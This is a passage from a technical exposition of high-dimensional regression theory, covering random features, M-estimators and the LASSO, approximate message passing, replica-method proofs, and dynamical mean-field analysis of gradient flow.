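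The solution shows that the error peak at d = n forms during training. In one example, the test error near d = n reaches a minimum between t = 1 and t = 10 before climbing to its peak, so stopping in that interval gives a lower test error than the least-squares solution. With many more features than samples, the test error can fall in two steps at very different times, although the training error shows only one time scale. With d = 2n, a small penalty, and large enough label noise and initial weights, the test error falls, rises and falls again, and the second fall takes exponentially longer to occur.

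With very many features, gradient flow fits the data quickly because every eigenvalue of the kernel is at least κ⋆². The slowest relaxation time is therefore at most 1/κ⋆², about 11 for the ReLU, whatever the dimension. Near d = n, the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero and training slows down, as it does in ordinary least squares near α = 1.

In a sequel, *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model*, Bodin and Macris (2022) extended the solution to general covariances and showed that a suitable covariance can produce any number of descents. They also found that the ratio (1 + g)² between test and training error holds at the end of training but not earlier. Their predicted curves matched those of gradient descent on MNIST well.

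In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) used dynamical mean-field theory for inputs whose variances follow a power law. In their equations each direction evolves separately, but the pull on it towards the teacher depends on its own past. In the notation used here, the pull starts at the classical strength αω, but its accumulated effect corresponds to the weaker αω/(1 + g), so the random data slow learning.

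### Where the equivalence fails

Inputs with the same covariance can give different generalisation errors if their lengths vary. Suppose half of all inputs are zero and the rest are √2 times longer than usual. The covariance is unchanged, but with two samples per parameter, only one per parameter carries information. The excess error of least squares with σ² = 0.25 is then infinite instead of 0.25.

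Heavy-tailed inputs have the same effect in a less obvious form. Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, multiplied each Gaussian input by its own random scale s and extended the replica calculation to this case. Fitting a sample then divides its residual by 1 + s²g, which differs from sample to sample, and the equation for uncorrelated inputs becomes

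g = 1/(λ + α × average of s²/(1 + s²g)).

If the inputs have finite variance, the excess error of ridge regression still falls as 1/α for large α. If they have infinite variance, it can fall faster, for example as 1/α² for inputs with Cauchy tails, provided the label noise has finite variance. This is because a few inputs with very large norm carry a signal much stronger than the noise.

A teacher that depends on only a few directions causes a different failure. Wen and colleagues studied random features with n and d proportional to D², which is enough data to learn quadratic functions. If the teacher depends on a single direction u, the student's output contains a multiple of (u·z)² − 1, whose distribution remains skewed even in infinite dimension. If the quadratic signal is spread over many directions, the sum of these terms is Gaussian. The Gaussian prediction is correct in both cases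 when training and testing both use square loss, but it fails for the single-direction teacher when either loss is not quadratic. They proved that a model that keeps the non-Gaussian term along u and replaces everything else with Gaussian variables works for a broad class of losses and teachers.

Learned features create such strong directions by themselves. According to *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025), the first gradient of the hidden layer consists of one dominant direction plus a random-looking bulk. The Gaussian equivalence then holds only after conditioning on an input's component along the dominant direction, and the network behaves like a polynomial model. Trained features can still pass the ridge test, as they did on Fashion-MNIST, but there Loureiro and colleagues measured the covariance after training, and the equations above do not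 predict that covariance.

### Newer results

*Anisotropic local law for non-separable sample covariance matrices* (2026) proves a strong form of the equivalence, in which a fixed matrix that depends only on means and covariances approximates the random inverse matrix behind the ridge formulas. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* uses finite-size guarantees on the prediction's relative error, so the formulas remain accurate even when the test error is very small.

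*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* predicts what happens when the student fits the teacher's gradients as well as its values. Fitting the gradients helps mainly when there are few features. With many features, it can make the student's predictions of the values less accurate, even without noise. The replica predictions agreed with simulations that used 100 raw inputs.

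Random features are also used to model diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) solves gradient flow for this case. *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (2025) explains that the eigenvalues form two groups with separate time scales, so the model generalises for a period before it memorises its training examples. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) derives the training and test errors along the whole path in a related model. In that model, the training loss vanishes in polynomial time, but memorisation takes superpolynomial time. Between these times, the model reproduces neither the data distribution nor the training set.

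*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies gradient flow with a fixed kernel when a fraction ε of the labels is random and the rest are the sign of a linear function of the input. Training to the end amounts to ridge regression with penalty κ⋆²/κ₁², as it does with very many random features. The best linear fit to the labels has slope a = (1 − ε)√(2/π), and the remaining variance 1 − a² acts as noise. The best penalty is therefore (1 − a²)/a², or about 1.45 when 20% of the labels are random.

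If the kernel's built-in penalty is smaller than this, as with the ReLU's 0.36, gradient flow has to stop early to reach its lowest error. If it is larger, the error falls until the end of training, but another kernel would do better. If the two are equal, the student that has fitted every random label reaches the lowest error possible with any kernel in the family at any training time.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained networks on 5,600 CIFAR10 images of cats and dogs, mixed with 1,400 images of cars that had random labels. In fixed-feature and shallow networks, the test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as the networks memorised the car labels. Large, deep convolutional networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting all the random labels. The kernel theory reproduces this behaviour at the critical penalty, but it does not explain how training gives a deep network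 a similar balance.

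## Other convex losses and penalties

Square loss gives great weight to large residuals, so a few badly wrong labels can spoil a least-squares fit. A ridge penalty shrinks weights but never makes them exactly zero, even if most features are irrelevant. Statisticians therefore use many other losses and penalties. The general problem is to minimise

L(w) = Σ ℓ(y − x·w) + Σ R(wⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the samples, the second over the weights, and both ℓ and R are convex. The minimiser ŵ is called an M-estimator. It usually has no explicit formula, so the random-matrix calculation for ridge regression doesn't carry over. The replica and cavity methods still work, and they reduce the problem to two problems with one unknown number each.

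### The proximal map and the Moreau envelope

In ridge regression, fitting a sample divides its residual by 1 + g. For a general loss, the cavity argument gives r = r₋ − gℓ′(r), where r₋ is the residual when the sample is left out. Equivalently, r minimises (r − r₋)²/(2g) + ℓ(r), which balances distance from r₋ against the loss.

Optimisation theory has a name for such a compromise. For a convex function f and a scale s > 0, the proximal map is

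prox_s[f](x) = the value of u that minimises (u − x)²/(2s) + f(u),

and the Moreau envelope M_s[f](x) is the minimum itself. The envelope is a smoothed copy of f that lies on or below f and has the same minimiser. The two are related by

prox_s[f](x) = x − s M_s[f]′(x),

so a proximal step on f is an ordinary gradient step on its envelope.

For f(x) = ½x², the proximal map divides x by 1 + s. For f(x) = |x|, it is soft thresholding, which moves x towards zero by s, or sets it to zero if |x| ≤ s. The envelope of |x| is x²/(2s) when |x| ≤ s and |x| − s/2 otherwise. This is a constant multiple of the Huber loss, a standard choice for data with outliers.

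### Two scalar problems

Advani and Ganguli carried out the replica calculation for any convex ℓ and R, assuming replica symmetry. Their result describes one typical sample and one typical weight. Let ε be the label noise and z a standard Gaussian number. Before the student fits the sample, its residual is ε + √q z, and afterwards it is

r = prox_g[ℓ](ε + √q z).

For the typical weight, the data act like a single noisy measurement w* + τz, and the penalty turns this measurement into the estimate

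ŵ = prox_{1/A}[R](w* + τz).

Four equations tie the two problems together. The first two describe how the samples act on a weight:

A = α E[M_g[ℓ]″(ε + √q z)],

τ² = α E[M_g[ℓ]′(ε + √q z)²]/A².

The other two describe how errors in the weights affect the samples:

g = E[prox_{1/A}[R]′(w* + τz)]/A,

q = E[(ŵ − w*)²].

The four unknowns are the order parameters. The excess error q is also the variance of the Gaussian noise that errors in the weights add to the residual of a new sample. The response g sets how far fitting moves a sample's residual. A measures how strongly the data pull a weight towards its true value, and τ² is the variance of the noise in the data's measurement of that weight.

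To recover ridge regression, set ℓ(r) = ½r² and R(w) = ½λw². The envelope of the loss is r²/(2(1 + g)), so A = α/(1 + g) and τ² = (q + σ²)/α. The estimate is ŵ = A(w* + τz)/(A + λ), which gives g = 1/(A + λ) and

q = (λ² + A²τ²)/(A + λ)².

Substituting A and τ² gives the two ridge equations.

### The LASSO

The LASSO combines the square loss with the penalty λ|w|, and people use it when they expect most weights to be zero. The loss is unchanged, so A = α/(1 + g) and τ² = (q + σ²)/α still hold. The proximal map of the penalty is soft thresholding with threshold θ = λ/A. Its slope is 1 where the estimate is non-zero and 0 elsewhere, so the third equation reads gA = φ, where φ is the fraction of non-zero weights in ŵ. Eliminating g gives

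A = α − φ and θ = λ/(α − φ).

The data therefore pull on each weight with a strength equal to the number of samples minus the number of non-zero weights, all divided by d.

Suppose the earlier example, with α = 2 and σ² = 0.25, has a sparse teacher. Only a tenth of its weights are non-zero, and these are drawn from a Gaussian with variance 10 so that the mean square over all weights stays at 1. Ridge regression with its best penalty still has an excess error of q = 0.175, because its error depends only on variances. Solving the LASSO equations gives a best penalty of about 0.80 and an excess error of 0.043, about a quarter of the ridge value. Least squares restricted to the non-zero weights would reach 0.013 if their positions were known in advance.

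The best penalty for prediction doesn't identify the relevant features well. In this example, 29% of the fitted weights are non-zero. They cover 88% of the features the teacher uses, but about 70% of them belong to features the teacher doesn't use.

Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016), in *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, give a simple formula for a related method. Suppose the student knows the sum of the absolute teacher weights and minimises the square loss without exceeding it. When the noise is weak, the error is

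q = σ²D/(α − D).

This is the least-squares formula σ²/(α − 1) with 1 replaced by D, the statistical dimension, which measures how much freedom the constraint leaves. If a tenth of the teacher weights are non-zero, D is about 0.33, so about one sample for every three parameters is enough for a stable fit.

### Maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice

Without a penalty, ŵ = w* + τz, so q = τ² and g = 1/A. The equations then reduce to

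q = E[M_g[ℓ]′(ε + √q z)²]/(α E[M_g[ℓ]″(ε + √q z)]²).

The classical formula for large α has the same form, but with ℓ in place of its envelope and ε in place of ε + √q z. Donoho and Montanari (2013), in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*, attribute the extra Gaussian noise to errors in the other weights, which affect the estimate of each weight when there are so many parameters.

The classical advice is maximum likelihood, which sets ℓ to minus the logarithm of the noise density. For large α, its error reaches the lower limit 1/(αJ(ε)). Here J is the Fisher information, the mean square of the derivative of the log density, and it is high when the density has sharp features. In the proportional limit, the relevant noise is ε + √q z. Integrating by parts and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

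q ≥ 1/(α J(ε + √q z)).

Added Gaussian noise blurs the density and lowers its Fisher information. Donoho and Montanari use a bound on this loss of information to show that

q ≥ 1/((α − 1) J(ε)).

The error is therefore at least n/(n − d) times the classical limit. The inefficiency is worst when α is close to 1 (*A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing*, 2021).

For Gaussian noise, least squares attains this bound. For other noise, maximum likelihood can do worse than least squares. With Laplace noise, whose density is ½e^(−|ε|), maximum likelihood minimises the sum of absolute residuals. It needs half as much data as least squares when there are very many samples per parameter, but at α = 2, solving the equations gives q ≈ 2.33 for maximum likelihood and q = 2 for least squares.

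The absolute loss can sometimes recover the teacher exactly from noisy labels. The square loss cannot do this with any penalty, because τ² = (q + σ²)/α never falls below σ²/α. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider noise that is exactly zero on a fraction of the samples and Gaussian on the rest. With enough samples, minimising the absolute residuals then gives q = 0, because the clean samples outweigh the noisy ones.

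### The optimal loss and penalty

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound becomes an equality when the envelope of the loss equals minus the log density of ε + √q z, up to a constant. Advani and Ganguli inverted this condition to find the best loss, and did the same for the penalty. Let p_q be the density of ε + √q z and π_τ the density of w* + τz. Then

ℓ_opt(r) = −M_q[log p_q](r),

R_opt(w) = −M_{τ²}[log π_τ](w),

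where q and τ² solve

τ² = 1/(α J(ε + √q z)),

q = the mean squared error of the posterior mean of w* given w* + τz.

With this penalty, the proximal map of a weight is the posterior mean, the best possible estimate from the noisy measurement. If the noise and the teacher are Gaussian, the formulas give ℓ_opt(r) = r²/(2σ²) and R_opt(w) = ½w², which is ridge regression with λ = σ².

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation uses the negative log of the noise density as the loss and that of the teacher density as the penalty. It returns the most probable weights instead of their posterior mean, and the two are close only when α is large. The optimal loss and penalty are smoothed versions of the MAP choices, with more smoothing when data are scarcer. As α falls towards zero, the optimal penalty becomes quadratic whatever the distribution of the teacher weights. Without a penalty, the optimal loss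 becomes quadratic as α approaches 1.

The reported saving of up to 20% of the data comes from an example in which the teacher weights and the noise both have Laplace distributions with the same variance. To bring the excess error down to 40% of the signal variance, the optimal method needs about 1.7 samples per parameter, ridge regression with its best penalty needs 2.1, and MAP needs 2.2. Ridge regression does slightly better than MAP here even though it ignores the shape of both distributions and MAP uses their exact densities. Simulations with a few hundred samples and parameters matched the predicted curves.

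Ridge regression also performs close to the optimum, and Advani and Ganguli found very little difference between the two at low α. The optimal method requires knowing both distributions, so a practitioner who has to estimate them may gain less than 20%.

If the noise and teacher densities are both log-concave, ℓ_opt and R_opt are convex and the estimator attains the Bayes-optimal error. Advani and Ganguli (2016), in *An equivalence between high dimensional Bayes optimal inference and M-estimation*, show this by arguing that two iterative algorithms, one for the M-estimator and one for the posterior mean, have the same fixed points. The argument also covers labels that depend non-linearly on x·w*. They call the argument heuristic, mainly because nobody had yet proved that the second algorithm computes the posterior mean. Barbier and colleagues have since proved the formula for the Bayes-optimal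 error.

Sparse teachers do not satisfy the condition. The slope of the posterior mean is the posterior variance divided by τ², which is at most 1 for a log-concave density. In the LASSO example, with τ² ≈ 0.147, the slope is about 2.6 at a measurement of 1.13, where a zero and a non-zero teacher weight are equally likely. No convex penalty can produce such a steep curve, because its proximal map never has a slope above 1. Advani and Ganguli left open how large the resulting gap is.

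### Approximate message passing

Approximate message passing (AMP) turns the cavity argument into an algorithm. David Donoho, Arian Maleki and Andrea Montanari proposed it in 2009 for sparse problems. For the LASSO, it starts from w⁰ = 0 and repeats three steps. The first computes an adjusted residual for each sample:

zᵗ = y − Xwᵗ + (φₜ/α) zᵗ⁻¹,

where φₜ is the fraction of non-zero weights in wᵗ, and the last term is absent at the start. The second forms a noisy measurement of each weight:

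hᵗ = wᵗ + Xᵀzᵗ/α.

The third applies soft thresholding to each entry of hᵗ, with threshold θₜ, and the result is wᵗ⁺¹.

Without the last term in the first step, this would be gradient descent on the square loss followed by thresholding. That term corrects for each sample's influence on its own prediction. In the previous round, a sample with adjusted residual zᵗ⁻¹ shifted the weights by x zᵗ⁻¹/α. Thresholding keeps this shift in only a fraction φₜ of the weights. Since |x|² is about 1, the shift changed the sample's own prediction by about (φₜ/α) zᵗ⁻¹. Adding this amount back gives the residual the sample would have had if the student had not been trained on it, as in the cavity argument.

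The correction keeps the errors in hᵗ Gaussian and independent of the teacher, so two numbers are enough to track the algorithm:

τₜ² = (qₜ + σ²)/α,

qₜ₊₁ = E[(ŵ − w*)²], where ŵ is w* + τₜz after soft thresholding at θₜ.

This recursion is called state evolution. In the LASSO example, with a threshold of 1.22τₜ, the excess error falls from 1 to 0.163, 0.060, 0.046 and 0.044, and settles at 0.043. Near the end, each step reduces the remaining gap to this limit about sevenfold.

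At a fixed point, the first step gives y − Xw = (1 − φ/α)z, which is the cavity result r = r₋/(1 + g). The third step requires each entry of Xᵀz/α to equal θ times the sign of the corresponding weight if that weight is non-zero, and to lie between −θ and θ if it is zero. Together, these conditions define the LASSO minimum with λ = θ(α − φ). AMP and the replica calculation therefore agree on both the minimiser and its error.

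Donoho and Montanari's version of approximate message passing for other losses applies the derivative of the Moreau envelope to the adjusted residuals and resets the smoothing scale at each step. The algorithm converges to the minimiser of the original, unsmoothed loss, even though the smoothing remains. In ten simulated problems, each with 1,000 samples, 200 parameters, the Huber loss and 5% outliers, the average errors stayed very close to the state evolution predictions throughout.

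AMP relies on the randomness of the inputs and can fail without it. Coolen, Sheikh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Replica analysis of overfitting in generalized linear regression models* that AMP diverges even when the inputs are mildly ill-conditioned or have non-zero mean. The minimiser still exists in such cases, and other algorithms can find it.

### How the predictions were proved

The first proof for the LASSO used AMP. In *The LASSO risk for gaussian matrices*, Bayati and Montanari (2010) started from their earlier theorem that state evolution is exact for Gaussian inputs after any fixed number of steps. They then proved that the AMP weights approach the LASSO minimiser, so the minimiser's error must be the one at the fixed point of state evolution. Because the proof takes the dimension to infinity before the number of steps, it guarantees any chosen accuracy after a number of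 steps that doesn't grow with d. Previous bounds on the LASSO error held only up to unknown constants or logarithmic factors.

Donoho and Montanari used the same approach for unpenalised losses when α is above 1. Their convergence proof requires the loss to have curvature bounded away from zero, which excludes the Huber and absolute losses. *LASSO risk and phase transition under dependence* (2021) extends the LASSO result to correlated Gaussian inputs and again confirms a replica prediction.

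The cavity argument itself can also become a proof. Noureddine El Karoui did this in 2013 for smooth losses with a ridge penalty, using leave-one-out estimates. For a general loss the cavity formula gives only an approximate new minimiser w̃, but the curvature that the penalty adds implies

|ŵ − w̃| ≤ |∇L(w̃)|/λ.

It is then enough to show that the gradient at the approximate solution is small.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues took a different route that involves no algorithm. Let e = w − w*. By introducing a vector u with one entry per sample, one can write the minimisation as a minimum over e and a maximum over u, in which the random inputs appear only in the term u·Xe. An inequality that Yehoram Gordon proved in 1988 compares this problem with a simpler one that has

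(|e| a·u + |u| b·e)/√d

in its place, where a and b are vectors of independent standard Gaussian numbers. This leaves n + d random numbers instead of nd. Gordon's inequality bounds the original problem from one side only. For convex problems one can exchange the minimum and the maximum, and the same inequality then supplies the other bound, an idea that Thrampoulidis and colleagues credit to Mihailo Stojnic.

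The simpler problem reduces to a min-max problem over four numbers, and its stationarity conditions match the four replica equations. The theorem covers arbitrary convex penalties and losses with kinks. It also covers noise with infinite variance if the loss grows at most linearly. It assumes Gaussian inputs, but in simulations with 768 parameters, results for two-valued inputs matched the predicted curves as well as results for Gaussian inputs did.

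Other proofs relax the assumption of independent entries. In 2008, Yoshiyuki Kabashima used replicas to derive a formula for rotationally invariant inputs, where X = UDVᵀ with U and V random rotations and D any fixed set of singular values. Gerbelot, Abbara and Krzakala (2020), in *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models*, proved the formula using a relative of AMP that alternates proximal steps with least-squares steps. They could show that algorithm's convergence only after adding a sufficiently large ridge penalty to the objective. Since the relevant quantities depend analytically on that penalty, they extended the result to smaller values. The theorem assumes that the fixed-point equations have exactly one solution. In simulations with 200 parameters, averaged over 100 runs, the errors agreed closely with the formula.

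Replica predictions still often come before proofs. For this reason, Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, label their formulas for a simplified language-model component "Results" rather than "Theorems".

### Why convexity supports replica symmetry

Replica symmetry fails if the loss has several valleys of nearly equal depth, because two copies in the same valley overlap more than two copies in different valleys.

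A convex loss cannot have separate valleys. Suppose its curvature is at least λ in every direction, as with any convex loss plus a ridge penalty. For any two weight vectors w₁ and w₂, the loss at their midpoint is below the average of their losses by at least (λ/8)|w₁ − w₂|². The midpoint can't have a loss below the minimum, so if both losses are within δd of the minimum, then

|w₁ − w₂|²/d ≤ 8δ/λ.

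All nearly optimal weight vectors are therefore close together. As the temperature falls to zero, δ does too, and every pair of copies has the same overlap in the limit. *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures* covers positive temperatures.

This argument holds even when the student's loss does not match the noise. Coolen and colleagues warn that replica symmetry may break when the assumed model is wrong, but it still holds if the problem is convex enough. The LASSO with fewer samples than parameters is harder because its loss is flat in some directions, so the midpoint argument does not apply directly. However, Bayati and Montanari's theorem confirms the replica-symmetric formula in this case.

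## Gradient flow on convex losses

The replica equations for a convex loss describe the minimiser ŵ. Approximate message passing can find ŵ, but most people use gradient descent. If the objective includes a ridge penalty λ, gradient flow converges to ŵ for any convex loss, and the distance to ŵ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), for the same reason as in ridge regression. This bound doesn't give the test error during training, and it can greatly underestimate the speed of convergence.

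For the square loss, the eigenvalues of XᵀX are enough to describe gradient flow. With other losses, a sample's contribution to the gradient is no longer proportional to its residual, so the weights don't evolve independently along the eigenvectors of XᵀX, and the eigenvalues aren't enough. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which Haim Sompolinsky and Annette Zippelius pioneered in 1982 for disordered magnets, can be used instead. It applies the cavity argument to the whole training path rather than the final weights, and describes the path of one typical weight and one typical sample.

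### One sample and one weight

Take the objective Σ ℓ(r) + ½λ|w|², where r = y − x·w is the residual of a sample. Gradient flow is then

dw/dt = Xᵀℓ′(r) − λw,

with ℓ′ applied to each residual.

Start with one sample. If the student trained without it, its residual at time t would be ε + ζ(t), where ε is the label noise and ζ(t) is the effect of the errors in the weights. The input x is independent of those weights, so ζ is a Gaussian process, which means that its values at any set of times are jointly Gaussian. With the sample included, it pushes the weights with a force xℓ′(r(s)) at every earlier time s. Let G(t,s) be the average effect at time t of a small unit push given to a weight at time s. Since |x|² is about 1, the pushes together change the sample's own prediction by the integral of G(t,s)ℓ′(r(s)), and

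r(t) = ε + ζ(t) − ∫ G(t,s) ℓ′(r(s)) ds,

where the integral runs from 0 to t.

Next take one weight, with teacher value w*. If the student already knew this value, the samples would still exert a random force F(t) on the weight, which is again a Gaussian process. An error w − w* shifts the residuals, and this has two effects. The slopes ℓ′ of the losses change at once, which pulls the weight towards w*. Later, the other weights adapt to the shifted residuals and partly make up for the error, which weakens the pull. The result is

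dw/dt = −λw − a(t)[w(t) − w*] + ∫ K(t,s)[w(s) − w*] ds + F(t).

Here a(t) is α times the average of ℓ″(r(t)), and K(t,s) measures the delayed effect. The integral is a memory term because it makes a weight's motion depend on its own past.

### The correlation and response functions

Four functions of two times connect these equations:

C(t,s) = E[(w(t) − w*)(w(s) − w*)],

B(t,s) = α E[ℓ′(r(t)) ℓ′(r(s))],

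G(t,s) = E[∂w(t)/∂F(s)],

K(t,s) = −α E[∂ℓ′(r(t))/∂ζ(s)] for s < t.

The correlation functions are C, the covariance of ζ, and B, the covariance of the random force F. At equal times, C(t,t) is the excess error q(t). G and K come from response functions, which describe how a small disturbance at time s changes a weight or a loss slope at time t.

The equation for one sample depends on C and G, which come from the weights, and the equation for one weight depends on a, B and K, which come from the samples. Despite this mutual dependence, one can solve the equations step by step from the start, because each function at time t depends only on earlier values. The computation grows with the number of time steps but not with d.

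The equations become much simpler when the number of samples per parameter, α, is large. Celentano, Cheng and Montanari (2026), in *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data*, explain that the memory term is then of order 1/α and the random force of order 1/√α, relative to the direct pull. Without these two terms, the weights follow gradient flow on the average loss over an infinite dataset, so the terms result from training repeatedly on a limited number of samples.

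### Two steps of gradient descent

The same equations hold for gradient descent with a fixed step size η if sums replace the integrals. With the square loss, ℓ′(r) = r and ℓ″ = 1, so the first steps are simple enough to calculate by hand. The example here again uses α = 2 and σ² = 0.25, with no penalty, zero initial weights and η = 0.2.

At the start q = 1 and the residuals have variance 1.25, so F(0) has variance 2.5. The first step gives

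w(1) − w* = 0.6[w(0) − w*] + 0.2F(0),

and the excess error falls to 0.36 + 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.46. There is no memory term yet, because the initial weights don't depend on the data.

The residual after this step is r(1) = ε + ζ(1) − 0.2r(0), which has variance 0.42. The second step is

w(2) − w* = 0.6[w(1) − w*] + 0.08[w(0) − w*] + 0.2F(1).

The middle term is the memory term, with coefficient αη² = 0.08. The force F(1) has variance 0.84 and covariance 1.2 with F(0), since both come from the same samples. Summing the terms gives q = 0.321, the same value as averaging over the eigenvalues of XᵀX. If the second step used new samples, the memory term and the correlation between the forces would vanish, and q would fall to 0.222.

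### What the theorem covers

Physicists used such equations for a long time without proof. In a paper first circulated in 2021, Celentano and colleagues proved them for a class of gradient flows that includes regression with a ridge penalty and any sufficiently smooth loss. The inputs must have independent entries with light tails, but the entries need not be Gaussian. They showed that over any fixed time span, the distribution of the d weight paths approaches the distribution of the single path in the DMFT equations, and likewise for the predictions. For Gaussian inputs, the theorem also covers averages of squares, such as q(t).

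This theorem does not assume convexity, and it extends to two-layer networks with a fixed number of hidden units. However, it requires the loss to have a continuous second derivative, which excludes some convex losses, including the absolute loss and the Huber loss. The theorem also does not cover the LASSO penalty.

The proof cuts time into small steps and rewrites each step as AMP followed by a change of variables. State evolution then gives the exact distribution for the discrete steps. The hard part is letting the step size go to zero. This relies on showing that the DMFT equations define a contraction, a map that brings any two candidate solutions closer together, which also proves that the equations have exactly one solution.

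Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method*, turn the cavity argument into a proof without going through AMP. They expand the path of a weight in powers of a single entry of X. When they sum over the entries belonging to one sample, the part of each path that does not depend on its entry adds up to the Gaussian term, and the linear part gives the memory term. The remaining terms are of order 1/√n. To show this, they prove that one entry of X has an effect of order 1/√n on any weight or prediction outside its own row and column. Their theorem covers discrete steps of any first-order method. In AMP the linear part vanishes, which explains why state evolution needs no memory term.

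Small batches change the equation for a sample. Fan and Wang (2026) prove in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* that a Poisson process, which jumps at random times, then drives the equation. Stochastic gradient descent draws each sample a random number of times per pass, and the sample changes the weights only when it is drawn. For the square loss, only the mean and variance of the jumps matter, so a Gaussian approximation such as the one Nishiyama and Imaizumi study gives the same errors. For other losses, the errors differ unless the step size is small, in which case both the Poisson and Gaussian versions reduce to gradient flow. Fan and Wang leave the behaviour at long times to future work.

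### The end of training

To compare gradient flow with the replica calculation, let t grow in the DMFT equations. Suppose the solution converges exponentially. This means that the weights, predictions and random forces settle at a rate of at least e^(−ct) for some c > 0, and that the effect of a push fades equally fast. After a long time the response then depends only on the delay τ = t − s, and its total

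g = ∫ G(τ) dτ, over all delays from 0 to infinity,

is finite. A constant force is a steady series of small pushes, so g is the response of the fitted weights from the replica and cavity calculations.

Since ℓ′(r(s)) settles to a constant for each sample, the equation for one sample becomes

r = ε + √q z − gℓ′(r),

where z is a standard Gaussian number. This is the proximal map of the loss with scale g. In the equation for one weight, the memory term combines with the direct pull into a single pull of strength A, and setting dw/dt to zero gives

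λw + A(w − w*) = F.

Celentano and colleagues prove that whenever the DMFT solution converges exponentially, its limit satisfies fixed-point equations of this kind. For a smooth convex loss with a ridge penalty, they also show that the solutions of these equations correspond one to one with those of the known equations for the empirical risk minimiser. With λ > 0 there is only one solution, and it gives the limiting error of ŵ. The known equations are the replica-symmetric equations for convex losses, so gradient flow ends at the error the replica method predicts.

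One can check this for ridge regression in a few lines. With ℓ′(r) = r, the equation for a sample gives r = (ε + √q z)/(1 + g). A constant shift in ζ therefore changes the settled residual by 1/(1 + g) of the shift. Without the delayed effect the residual would change by the whole shift, so the total memory ∫K is the difference multiplied by α:

α − ∫K = α/(1 + g).

The response G follows the equation for one weight without the random force and the teacher:

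dG/dτ = −(λ + α)G(τ) + ∫ K(τ − s) G(s) ds, with G(0) = 1.

Now integrate over all delays. G falls from 1 to 0, so the left side gives −1, and the memory term gives the product of ∫K and g. Therefore

1 = g(λ + α − ∫K) = g(λ + α/(1 + g)),

which is the ridge equation g = 1/(λ + α/(1 + g)). The equation for q then follows as in the cavity argument.

In the ridge example with α = 2 and λ = 0.25, subtracting the total memory of 0.82 from the direct pull of 2 gives the pull of 1.18 found earlier. The memory is short, as K falls from 2 for an error in the immediate past to 0.50 after half a time unit and 0.19 after a full unit.

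### Two times in place of two copies

A calculation with copies of the system agrees with one that follows a single path. The reason is easiest to see at positive temperature, where random noise of strength 1/β disturbs gradient flow. This process, called Langevin dynamics, eventually samples weights from the Gibbs distribution. At two late times that are close together, the errors w − w* have nearly the same overlap as a copy with itself, q + g/β. If the times are far apart, the noise has made the two samples effectively independent, and their overlap is q, the value for two different copies. The gap between the two overlaps is g/β because of the fluctuation–dissipation relation, under which the response G(τ) equals −β times the slope of the correlation.

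Fan, Ko and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear regression in *Dynamical mean-field analysis of adaptive Langevin diffusions*. They show that the long-time limit of DMFT satisfies the replica-symmetric equations if, after a long time, the correlations and responses depend almost entirely on the delay and the fluctuation–dissipation relation holds. Both conditions hold if the posterior satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, which guarantees that Langevin dynamics converges to the posterior exponentially fast. Such an inequality holds, for instance, when the posterior is log-concave, the labels are very noisy or the number of samples is large.

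The theorem gives a new proof of the replica formula, even for a student who assumes the wrong distribution of teacher weights. Fan and colleagues note that rigorous long-time analyses of DMFT are rare outside models with rotational symmetry. A more recent example is *Dynamical mean-field limit and replica-symmetric free energy for the orthogonally-invariant SK model* (2026), which derives replica-symmetric fixed-point conditions from the dynamics of a spin glass.

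### When convergence is proved

Celentano and colleagues prove exponential convergence of gradient flow in two cases:

- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that ℓ″ is at least some c > 0 everywhere, and α is above 1.
- The loss is convex and there is a ridge penalty.

In the first case the data provide the curvature, because the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX is close to (√α − 1)². The objective's curvature is therefore at least about c(√α − 1)² + λ in every direction. Many common losses become flat or nearly straight for large residuals, so they aren't strongly convex and need the penalty. The logistic loss is one of them, and on separable data it has no finite minimiser without a penalty, as the section on the perceptron explains. The paper calls the general conditions for exponential convergence an open problem.

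Unpenalised least squares shows why the definition includes the response as well as the weights. For α below 1, the weights converge exponentially at rate (1 − √α)². But a perturbation of the weights along a direction with no data never decays, so G(τ) levels off at 1 − α and g is infinite. For the same reason, the initial weights still affect the final error. At α = 1 the response decays to zero, but only as 1/√(πτ), so g is again infinite.

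DMFT can also give the exact speed, although so far only by a heuristic argument. Near the minimum, each sample contributes its own curvature D = ℓ″(r). Celentano and colleagues replace the changing curvatures with these final values and take the Laplace transform of the response, Ĝ(u) = ∫ e^(−uτ) G(τ) dτ. In the notation used here, it satisfies

Ĝ(u) = 1/(u + λ + α E[D/(1 + DĜ(u))]).

When D = 1 and u = 0, this is the ridge equation. In general, it gives the eigenvalues of a Marchenko–Pastur matrix with weighted samples, and the smallest eigenvalue is the rate of convergence.

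For example, take α = 2 and λ = 0.25 with a smooth version of the Huber loss. Suppose that at the minimum a fifth of the residuals lie where the loss is straight (D = 0) and the rest where it is quadratic (D = 1). Only 1.6 samples per parameter then contribute curvature, and the rate is

0.25 + (√1.6 − 1)² ≈ 0.32.

The square loss has a rate of 0.42. The standard bound guarantees a rate of only 0.25 because it uses the smallest curvature anywhere in weight space, including where every residual is large. Such a bound can't be used to distinguish the two losses from a much worse one, while the DMFT rate shows that ignoring outliers reduces the speed by about a quarter here.

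### The order of limits

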